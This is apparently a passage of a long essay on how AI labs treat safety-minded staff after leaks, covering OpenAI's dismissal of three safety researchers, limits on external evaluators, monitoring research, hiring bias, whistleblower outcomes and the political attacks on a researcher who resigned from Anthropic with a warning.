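The terms do restrict contact between employees and assessors. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the conditions disclosed by one of the four, Apollo Research. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack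 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as better than nothing but thinks they could deter staff further, coming after the dismissals. The worry is reasonable, because an employee who wants to tell an assessor something unwelcome has to let her employer find out first, a few weeks after it fired three people over contacts with outsiders. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which gives some protection.

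The Astra leak may not have caused these limits. During METR's investigation in the summer, before The Information published anything, OpenAI was already worried about outsiders seeing its intellectual property. Balesni says that in his last week at the company, auditors were still negotiating small improvements to their access. The leak probably helped the people at OpenAI who wanted tight terms, but they might have gotten those terms anyway.

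### The 2024 precedent

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 similarly began with an internal investigation into leaking. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired at the same time, had also worked on that team before moving to other research.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the document he had shared with three outside researchers was about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing drafts for feedback was normal at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had given him a warning after he sent the board a memo criticising the company's defences against foreign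 spies, and that OpenAI's lawyers had asked whether his team was loyal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised internally did not lead to his departure, and it disputed many of his later claims about its work.

In both years OpenAI fired safety researchers over material that they said they had cleaned of secrets and shared with other safety researchers. Both times, the researchers and the company disagreed about whether this was normal collaboration or a breach. But Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. Some safety staff would welcome stricter controls rather than more openness, at least on the technology itself.

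Dismissals also account for only a small share of the safety staff that labs lose. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight employees known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company by May 2024. OpenAI had fired two of them, and the others had left without any accusation of leaking. Companies also fire other staff for leaks. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information, and nobody suggested that they were AI safety researchers. Two episodes at OpenAI are too few to show that it treats safety staff more harshly than other suspected leakers.

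### Why safety staff look suspicious

Investigators who start by looking for a motive may quickly turn to the safety team, even if they have nothing against it. The Astra story warned about models whose reasoning people can't read, and Balesni and Korbak had been lead authors on a well-known paper about that danger. Managers often know who holds such views. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign, so the few who didn't would have been easy to remember. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner and three other safety-minded employees appeared not to have signed.

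Employees' worries about AI can't alone explain the 2026 dismissals, however. In their letter, the three researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace frontier AI development. The company fired almost none of them.

The three stood out more clearly for their outside contacts. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had come from Anthropic. Their friends and former colleagues now work for the organisations that evaluate OpenAI or compete with it. Korbak's job as METR's contact also involved talking to such people, as did Balesni's work seeking an agreement among several companies. An engineer who speeds up a data centre has much less reason to message anyone outside the company.

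Safety staff use material from several teams, so their names appear in the access records of many documents that later leak. When an investigator looks for employees who knew about a design, disliked it and talk to outsiders, a large share of the matches will be safety staff, most of whom fit the description because they do their work properly.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, two of whom leak, and its monitoring system flags 95% of leakers and 5% of everyone else. On average, the system will flag 1.9 leakers and 49.9 innocent employees, or about 52 people. Under 4% of those flagged are leakers, because so few employees leak.

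The false alarms won't be spread evenly across the workforce. If 100 of the 1,000 employees work on safety, and the system treats frequent outside contact as a warning sign, it might wrongly flag 30% of them and only about 2% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is still about 5%, but 30 of the 50 innocent people who have to explain themselves are safety staff, who make up a tenth of the workforce.

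A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. With the same accuracy, it would reduce the group to about four people, 42% of whom would be leakers. But the traits an investigator notices in safety researchers tend to occur together. Suppose the second check looks for disappearing messages, and 95% of leakers use them but so do 60% of the innocent people already flagged. About 32 people would remain, and fewer than 6% of them would be leakers. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, finding them on a researcher's phone is weak evidence of leaking.

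OpenAI was investigating a particular story, not screening its whole staff at random, and perhaps only a limited number of people knew about the design. If 50 people knew and one of them talked, a person flagged by the same test, with its 95% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, has a 28% chance of being the leaker. That is a good reason to question the person, who is still more likely to be innocent.

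What a company does after it flags someone therefore matters most. A short interview that clears 30 people is a nuisance, but a search of their phones is likely to turn up something, because most people have at some point used an unapproved app, kept access they no longer needed or forwarded a message they shouldn't have. The company can then fire an employee for a real violation that it would never have found, or would have ignored, if it hadn't already suspected them. OpenAI's public charge against the three is consistent with this sequence, but also with serious misconduct that the company has chosen not to describe.

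### The case for watching employees

Labs do have to look for leakers and spies. Weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A spy would want the access that safety researchers have and could pose as a worried idealist, so exempting safety staff from scrutiny would encourage spies to join safety teams.

Disappearing messages are also a fair concern for an employer, because although they protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, they destroy the record that could show whether an employee discussed company secrets. Korbak could have kept the whole conversation on OpenAI's own system, where he and Greenblatt were already talking. An employer could reasonably require staff to use approved channels for contact with auditors, provided that staff know the rule beforehand. The researchers themselves asked OpenAI to set out clearly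 how employees may work with outside safety groups.

The US government faced this problem on a much larger scale after Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, passed diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with access to classified networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. Standards issued the next year required agencies to monitor what people did on those networks and to train staff to report warning signs in their colleagues. More than four million people held security clearances at the time, and almost none of them had leaked anything.

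Obama's order stated that the programme must not aim to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. But Marisa Taylor and Jonathan Landay of the McClatchy newspapers reported in 2013 that it covered even the Peace Corps and the Department of Education, which have little to do with espionage. They found that officials were encouraging employees to watch their co-workers for signs such as money troubles, odd working hours and unexplained travel. Many harmless people show those signs, just as many harmless researchers use Signal.

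That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's secrets. The programme failed to stop him, but we can't judge from its record whether such programmes work, because agencies were still introducing it and leaks that monitoring prevents never become news. Manning and Snowden both copied documents in bulk, which a computer can detect without anyone knowing the employee's opinions or friends. This kind of detection would suit a lab that wants to protect its model weights, because it responds to unusual copying and puts fewer innocent safety researchers under suspicion. It would do little to stop someone from describing a design to a reporter from memory, which may be how the Astra story got out.

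### How monitoring changes behaviour

Research on ordinary workplaces gives some reason to doubt that more monitoring improves conduct. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples with 23,461 participants, Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples the same year and found similar effects. Monitoring had correlations of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction, and practically zero with performance. It also had a correlation of 0.09 with misbehaviour at work, meaning that monitored workers misbehaved slightly more. These effects are small, and the last accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misbehaviour between workers.

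Thiel and colleagues studied whether monitoring causes rule-breaking. In a survey of just over 100 US employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and damage property. Employers might simply monitor difficult workforces more closely, so the researchers also gave tasks to about 200 other employees and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The half who were told this cheated more. Thiel and colleagues suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among those who felt their employer treated them fairly.

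Cheating on a short task is very different from leaking a model's design, and a safety-motivated leaker would probably feel more responsible than most people. The finding about fairness seems more relevant. An employee who thinks her company treats worried people honestly has a better reason to complain internally and wait for an answer. In 2016, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which studies insider threats for the US government, similarly argued that employers rely too heavily on restriction and punishment, and that insiders do less harm where staff feel engaged, connected to colleagues and supported by the organisation. Its survey of organisations was small and only showed a correlation, which may arise because trustworthy staff make it easy for an employer to be supportive.

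None of these studies measured whether monitored employees stop reporting dangers. They suggest that surveillance does modest harm on average, but the effect could be much larger for a few people whose job is to deliver bad news without showing up in averages over call centres and offices.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

The claim that the dismissals frightened OpenAI's remaining safety staff rests mainly on the three researchers' own accounts. They wrote that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. Wang later said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. All three have an interest in the dispute. But frightened employees who still work at OpenAI have good reason not to confirm the story, so we would expect little public evidence even if the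 fear were widespread.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI's leaders say that its researchers argue about safety every day, often critically, and work with outside evaluators continued after the dismissals. But managers can't easily know about warnings they don't receive, and cooperation approved by management is weak evidence of what an employee would risk without approval.

Staff spoke up before the dismissals. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, management ignored a good warning while the culture was still fairly open. Being ignored, which leakers did not cause, may discourage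 staff as much as fear does.

Fear does more damage when fewer people know about a problem. Suppose 20 employees notice the same hazard and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is about 99%. If the dismissals reduce each person's chance to 5%, it falls to 64%. If secrecy means that only three employees can see the hazard, the same reduction lowers the chance of a report from 49% to 14%. The figures are invented, but they show why surveillance does more harm in a lab that has already compartmentalised its work. After a leak, a company is likely to both monitor its staff and compartmentalise their work.

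The Astra leaker, whoever it was, contributed to this, but OpenAI chose to ask for the phones and to fire three people without a public explanation that their colleagues could learn from. A calmer employer might have responded to the same violations by issuing warnings and publishing a rule about Signal. Someone who is thinking of leaking can't count on a calm employer, though, and investigators will probably first question the employees who agree with the leaker about the danger.

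## Reluctance to hire people with safety concerns

Instead of questioning its safety researchers after every leak, a lab could take the easier option of hiring fewer people like them. Outsiders would barely notice, because rejected applicants usually never learn the reason and so have less to report than dismissed employees. This form of backlash could be common and still leave almost no evidence, so much of the case for expecting it comes from economic theory.

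### How one person's act affects other applicants

A hiring manager can test whether an applicant writes good code, but not whether he will keep the company's secrets for years while disagreeing with how it uses them. McCrate (2006) notes in *Why Racial Stereotyping Doesn’t Just Go Away* that employers care more about honesty and work ethic, which are hard to observe, than about skills. OpenAI likewise said in its statement on the October 2026 dismissals, reproduced by Financial Express, that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

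Employers who can't observe the trait they care about may judge people by a trait they can observe. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it doesn't require hostility toward the group. The usual examples are race and sex, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that the trait can also be one people choose, such as membership in a club. A recruiter could similarly judge candidates by whether they signed a petition about AI risk or previously worked at an outside evaluator.

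Fang and Moro trace the theory to two economists. Edmund Phelps (1972) assumed that groups really do differ on average. His employer combines what she learns about the applicant with what she believes about his group:

estimate = w × applicant's own score + (1 − w) × group average

Here w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Suppose an applicant scores 95 out of 100 for loyalty at interview and his group averages 90. Interviews are a poor measure of loyalty, so w is only 0.2 and the manager's estimate of his loyalty is 91. Then someone else in the group leaks, and the manager lowers her estimate of the group's average to 70. Her estimate of the applicant falls to 75, though he gave the same answers. If she were judging his coding from a reliable test, with w at 0.8 and the same scores, the same drop in the average would lower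 her estimate only from 94 to 90.

Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that employers' expectations can create differences between groups that start out the same. In his model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers can check their skills only at a cost. If employers expect few members of a group to have trained, they offer the group less, so fewer members train and the expectation comes true. Something similar could happen at a lab if managers distrust employees with safety concerns. The managers might share less with these employees and listen to them less, which could convince some of them that complaining internally is pointless and lead one to contact a journalist.

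Phelps's assumption holds at labs in one narrow sense, because only a person who worries about safety would leak for safety reasons. But employees also leak for money, out of spite or to impress a rival, and people who care about safety may leak for these reasons less often than others. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) surveys newer models in which employers hold biased or mistaken beliefs about a group, and a single dramatic incident could easily produce such a belief.

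### The hiring threshold

Suppose the manager is choosing between two applicants, and the better one has public worries about AI. She should hire him if

V > p × L

where V is his extra value per year, p is the extra chance per year that he causes a serious incident, and L is what the incident would cost. The figures here are invented for illustration. If V is $200,000 and L is $500 million, the decision flips when p reaches 0.04% a year, or one in 2,500. At 0.02% the expected loss is $100,000 and she hires him. At 0.06% it is $300,000 and she doesn't.

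Interviewers can't measure a probability that small, and one incident could raise their estimate above the threshold for rejecting a candidate. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed the petition to pace AI development, including her, made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If one signer sabotaged a project within a year, the rate among signers would be one in 1,386, or 0.07%. A manager who took that figure at face value would reject all the other signers. That would give the figure far too much weight, since a single incident is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.002% and 0.4%.

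The threshold also depends on the job. A researcher worth $5 million a year more than the next candidate is worth hiring at up to a 1% risk, but a junior applicant worth only $10,000 more is worth hiring only up to 0.002%. Labs also have plenty of junior applicants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains early-career safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Any new reluctance would therefore probably most affect people starting their careers, who have no track record to set against the group average.

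A lab can also hire the worried applicant but keep him away from sensitive material. If that lowers the possible loss to $50 million, the threshold rises to 0.4% and the lab hires him. Hiring figures would then look normal, but the new employee would have too little access to find many problems.

### Fewer objections inside the lab

If 9% of lab employees share the petitioners' worries, a randomly chosen team of ten has a 61% chance of including at least one of them. If hiring managers halve that share, the chance falls to 37%. More teams would then make risky decisions with no one inclined to object.

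Applicants can respond by hiding their opinions, which is easier than hiding their race or sex. The three dismissed researchers had been open about their opinions. While at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote on Twitter that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Applicants who read those posts and then heard about the dismissals might well delete similar posts of their own.

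Such screening would also miss the people it was meant to catch. Someone already planning to leak has the most reason to hide his views, so a manager who rejects openly worried applicants mostly rejects candid ones. People who hid their concerns to get hired can't easily start objecting in their first month. They also have little evidence about whether speaking up is safe. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues, a company that had punished people for raising concerns would have strong reasons to deny it, so its assurances don't settle the question.

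The manager's formula leaves out the benefit of these objections. An employee who is as likely to prevent a $500 million accident as to cause a $500 million incident adds no net risk. But people at the company would remember the incident for years, while no one would record the accident that was prevented.

### What happened to whistleblowers elsewhere

Studies of whistleblowers in other industries give some idea of how employers treat people they consider disloyal. These studies are only an analogy, because most of their subjects reported wrongdoing and none is known to have sabotaged anything.

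The bleakest figures come from research that the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published in 1999. Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in the interview *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that 69% of those who reported internally and 84% of those who reported outside their organization were fired or had to resign or retire. She found most of her 394 whistleblowers through a support line that a magazine had advertised, which people whose complaints went smoothly had little reason to call. In a 2011 national survey that CFA Institute cites, only 22% of employees who had reported wrongdoing said they faced retaliation. That survey probably includes many minor complaints, so the rate for people who expose a serious danger is likely between these figures.

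*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 27 cases in which employees exposed fraud at large US companies. In 37% of the cases, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those whose names came out, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly, and many said they had to move to another industry. Later researchers pointed out that the 82% figure is based on only 17 people.

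The same study found that journalists who broke fraud stories did slightly better in their careers than comparable colleagues. They had the same reputation for exposing secrets, but not their own employers' secrets. Auditors fared worse. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the account that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in other ways. External evaluators of AI labs are in a similar position to these auditors.

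*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) followed people for longer and found milder effects. It studied employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the US government. More than a third said their employers had fired them. But the 89 whose profiles the researchers found on a professional networking site had a new job within about a year on average, and 52% of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had an equivalent or better job, though 42% worked in a different industry. Their incomes were up to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues.

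These results are probably too optimistic. People whose careers collapsed are less likely to keep an online profile, and the income figures are estimates based on each person's neighbourhood. The whistleblowers also had legal protection and could expect a reward of about $140,000 on average. A leaker or saboteur would have neither, and a prospective employer could cite a broken contract or a crime as a reason not to hire them.

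This research suggests that whistleblowers often face retaliation. Where studies also tracked people in similar jobs, it was only to compare those people's careers with the whistleblower's. Nobody seems to have measured whether people with opinions similar to the whistleblower's then found it harder to get hired, as statistical discrimination predicts.

### Evidence from AI labs

There is very little direct evidence that any lab avoids applicants with safety concerns. A brief search of news coverage found no manager, recruiter or applicant who had said so on the record, though it may have missed some. *How to Stay Healthy and Well* is a guide for people in conflict with frontier labs, and its author describes being threatened by a lab leader. It lists "professional blacklisting" among the dangers, which shows that some people fear being shut out of the industry, but it gives no example.

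Several well-known safety staff have moved between labs without difficulty. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and that Lilian Weng, its safety lead, later joined the startup Thinking Machines. But both were senior and had resigned, and nobody had accused them of leaking. Rival labs' decisions on whether to hire the researchers OpenAI dismissed would be better evidence. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had suspected, which shows that a safety nonprofit will overlook such a suspicion, but a nonprofit has different secrets to protect than a lab does.

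Even a clear drop in safety staff would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect departures rather than less hiring. Transformer found that of ten people credited with substantive work on OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for safety research, three were still at the company in May 2024. Managers there may also have become wary of safety-minded colleagues after the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which involved no leak or sabotage.

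### What pushes labs to hire them anyway

Labs compete for a small number of excellent researchers, many of whom are worried about AI. If Wang's guess is right, rejecting everyone who signed the petition would exclude roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce. Concern about AI is also a less useful warning sign now that, as KJZZ notes, some of the companies' executives have called for slowing down. A manager who wanted to screen applicants would probably look for something narrower, such as a habit of criticising employers in public.

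Labs also risk their reputation if they reject applicants for having safety concerns. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs are scared their employees will conclude they work for the bad guys, because this would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety staff founded, has the most to lose, because a known policy of rejecting such applicants would undermine its main selling point to recruits, its focus on safety. But this risk only deters labs if people are likely to find out, and hiring decisions are easy to keep quiet.

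The law does little to protect job applicants. According to *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply* (Eisenstadt and Pacella, 2018), US civil rights laws cover applicants, but major whistleblower statutes such as Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act do not. The law firm Mintz (2014) describes a man who said a contractor had refused to hire him because he had been a whistleblower. A trial court dismissed his claims, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the laws he relied on didn't cover applicants. British law has the same gap outside the National Health Service, according to Protect's *Job Applicants*. Closing this gap would help applicants who had already reported something, but not those who merely share a leaker's opinions, because they haven't blown the whistle.

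### Whether safety-minded people should take these jobs

If labs stop hiring people who worry about safety, how much that matters depends on what such people achieve there. Some of the industry's harshest critics think they shouldn't work at labs at all. They argue that safety teams make a reckless company look responsible, which helps it attract idealistic engineers and fend off regulation. They also argue that safety research can't keep up with the pace at which labs build larger models, so the role is close to ceremonial, and that some jobs recruiters present as safety work mainly help the company sell products. If the critics are right, a lab that turns these applicants away loses some of its respectability, and the applicants can do something more useful.

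Defenders reply that someone has to know what is going on inside the labs. They think engineers take a danger more seriously when they have lunch every day with a colleague who worries about it. Employees can also leave a written record of warnings that might matter after an accident, and they will already be in place if leadership ever becomes more receptive.

OpenAI's recent history partly supports both sides. The three dismissed researchers had helped with the pacing petition, the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and the effort to get labs to keep their models' reasoning readable, and outsiders could not have done all of that. But OpenAI went ahead with the kind of model design they had warned against.

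The effect of rejecting these applicants depends largely on who gets the job instead. If a lab rejects a worried engineer and hires an equally good one who isn't worried, its models come out on the same schedule and it has one fewer internal critic. The critics' argument is stronger for people too talented for the lab to replace, but a lab is also least likely to reject them. A rejected safety researcher can often do similar work at a nonprofit or a university, though without access to the newest models. The loss is probably smaller than the number of lost jobs would suggest, and largest for work that requires inside access to the lab.

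Some of these critics also say that the best reason to have safety researchers inside labs is that one of them might expose dangerous practices. Even in their view, a leak or act of sabotage has a downside if it makes labs stop hiring the people most likely to report the next danger.

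## Political discrediting of AI safety

In September 2026, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led his own AI companies, accused an organised movement of stage-managing Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Coxon had just announced with a public warning. If readers believe the accusation, made in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), it will also harm many people who never met Coxon. In the same essay, Goertzel wrote, half-joking, that he would probably hire Coxon "if he wasn't a doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The remark comes close to admitting a kind of hiring bias that usually stays hidden.

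### How one resignation became evidence against a movement

Coxon had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post of 8 September drew more than 170 million views, and senators were citing it within days. His critics don't accuse him of leaking anything, so their reaction shows how opponents of AI safety treat lawful speech.

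Supporters and critics both called Coxon a "whistleblower". He rejects the word in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, saying he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. The label sounds like praise, but it meant critics could present him as a failed whistleblower, because people expect a whistleblower to reveal something hidden. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article, retells the case against Coxon that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made on a podcast. It points out that Coxon produced no memo, no data and no concealed incident.

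Critics then linked Coxon to organisations and their funders. Goertzel reports that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Effective altruism is a philosophy of doing as much good as possible, and its followers fund much of the work on AI safety. Goertzel adds that in 2022 Coxon received a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel gives the amount as $20,159 but calls the exact figure "online gossip". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Goertzel mentions twice that the crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried came from the effective altruism movement, then concedes that it would be unfair to judge the whole movement by his conduct.

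By this point the argument has shifted from whether AI might kill people to Coxon himself. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a long-time believer who joined the labs to change them from inside and timed his exit for effect. The Hindustan Times profile supports part of this, since Coxon read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with London's rationalists, an online community that has long worried about AI. But a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher", and when a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous, Coxon stayed, which would be odd for an activist who had joined to slow the work down.

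### Which criticisms were fair

Some of the criticisms would apply even if a stranger with no friends in AI safety had posted the same warning. Amuse on X reports that when WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." That seems inconsistent with his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly. He could reply that a race may be reckless even if everyone in it follows their own safety procedures, but it is reasonable to ask him about the discrepancy. Sacks's objection that a forecast isn't a disclosure is also fair.

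The scholarship and the fellowship are irrelevant under this test, because the warning would be just as true or false if it came from a stranger who had neither.

The dispute over Coxon's publicity is harder to judge. On 9 September the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he replied, "Not at all." The technology publication Pirate Wires later obtained an email from the same day in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book him for another interview. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats the email as proof that he misled the public. Coxon told The Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, and that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. If the email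 is genuine, his answer to Baier looks too sweeping.

How much that matters depends on how far the warning relied on Coxon's word. His most newsworthy claim was his testimony that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. Others at the labs confirmed it within hours. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, said 70%. A reader who thinks Coxon is a liar still has to account for these estimates. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires investigation doesn't challenge what he said about risk.

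RedState also lists the firm's other clients, including the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, which is guilt by association at two removes. Asianet Newsable's list also includes Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and one of the best-known critics of people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, so the firm's clients don't share one agenda.

### Huang and Sacks

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that labs train on, made both kinds of criticism. According to an investor cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*, Huang said at a conference two days after the resignation that Coxon's comments were "deeply untrue" and arrogant. The Hindustan Times profile adds that Huang admired Coxon's courage. In a later CBS interview, quoted in BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes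 back on AI doomsday claims*, he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that such predictions were "not grounded in science".

Whether the predictions have a scientific basis is open to argument, but nobody has a scientific basis for exactly zero either. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that a few weeks earlier Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Huang then questioned the motives of AI leaders who warn of doom, in the remark that gave Hong (2026) the title *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He also told CBS that those calling for a slowdown wanted relief from existing law. An interest in the outcome is a reason to check what someone says, and Huang's own statements need checking too, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales.

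Sacks made the more developed argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces a statement in which Sacks told them to go ahead. He said the two companies set the pace, so they can stop building their unreleased models without asking anyone if the models are too dangerous. He argued that insisting on regulation first would show that they want either "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, or "an election-season psyop". Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that he also disputed METR's independence.

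Part of this argument is economically sound. If a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on testing, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily absorb the cost, while a startup that has raised $30 million would probably close. So incumbents can gain from rules they say they dislike. That doesn't show they are wrong about the danger, and the advantage depends on the law, since a rule that covers only the most expensive models would exempt the startup. In advising a lab to slow down alone, Sacks also ignores the reason Amodei gave for wanting coordination, which was that a lab that slows by itself loses its lead to those that don't. Sacks concedes a version of this problem when he says China is unlikely to join a global agreement.

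The incumbent argument fits company executives much better than it fits Coxon. He accused the two leading labs by name, left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, and, according to RedState, still holds shares in OpenAI, which might lose value in a slowdown. RedState treats the shares he gave up as a sign that he had no "skin in the game", while other outlets described giving them up as a sacrifice.

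Sacks had opposed Anthropic's proposals for at least 16 months when Coxon's resignation gave him a person to attach that opposition to. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article that collects his statements, shows him questioning Anthropic's "agenda" on a podcast in May 2025. That October, he accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

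### What a funding link can show

Almost anyone who works on AI safety can be linked to the same few donors. Amuse on X reports that three of the people who first shared Coxon's post ran or worked for advocacy groups. It also reports that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended grants of $516,000 to one such group and more than $2 million to another in 2025 alone. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. But the article also says, "No document shows Tallinn directing a post."

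Such links are weak evidence of orchestration if most people in the field have them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a movement orchestrated a resignation, and that 95% of people in orchestrated cases would have links to the movement's donors. If the field is so small that 80% of people acting alone would have them too, finding a link raises the chance of orchestration only to 23%. If just 10% of people acting alone had such links, finding one would raise it to 70%. Critics tend to write as if the links were that rare, but the field looks more like the first case.

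In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Moskovitz and Tuna built, funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. A donor who invested early in Anthropic was thus paying for an inquiry into its main rival. Readers of the inquiry ought to know about this link, but the financial interests are mixed, because Coefficient's future budget depends on AI companies doing well on the stock market, which a serious slowdown could prevent.

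Critics have since applied the method to journalists. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) traces funding for the newsletter Transformer to the same grantmaker. Transformer's editor had called for Huang's resignation over a matter unrelated to Coxon. The newsletter discloses the funding on its ethics page, which makes the tie easy to find and much less scandalous, but people who read only the exposé won't know it was disclosed.

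The method also makes it easy to overstate the evidence. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) claimed that ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drafted the senator's bill to ban superintelligent AI. Its author later issued a correction because, according to the sources, the group had written the British bill and consulted on the American one. Legislators routinely consult campaigners, so consulting on a bill is quite different from drafting it.

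### What a crime would add

Opponents smear even people who merely resign, but a worried employee would still have something to lose by turning to sabotage, because more people would believe the attacks. Sacks would probably have opposed Coxon whatever he did. But someone who follows AI only casually had to weigh a stranger's online scholarship records against a plausible young researcher and senior colleagues who agreed with him. If Coxon had committed a crime, that person would have found it far easier to side against him.

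A researcher who sabotaged an AI lab would lose his defenders, and his warning would then rest on the word of someone who had committed a crime. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. Neither could easily have supported someone who had just wrecked a training project, because the company would be the victim and its lawyers would be preparing for a trial.

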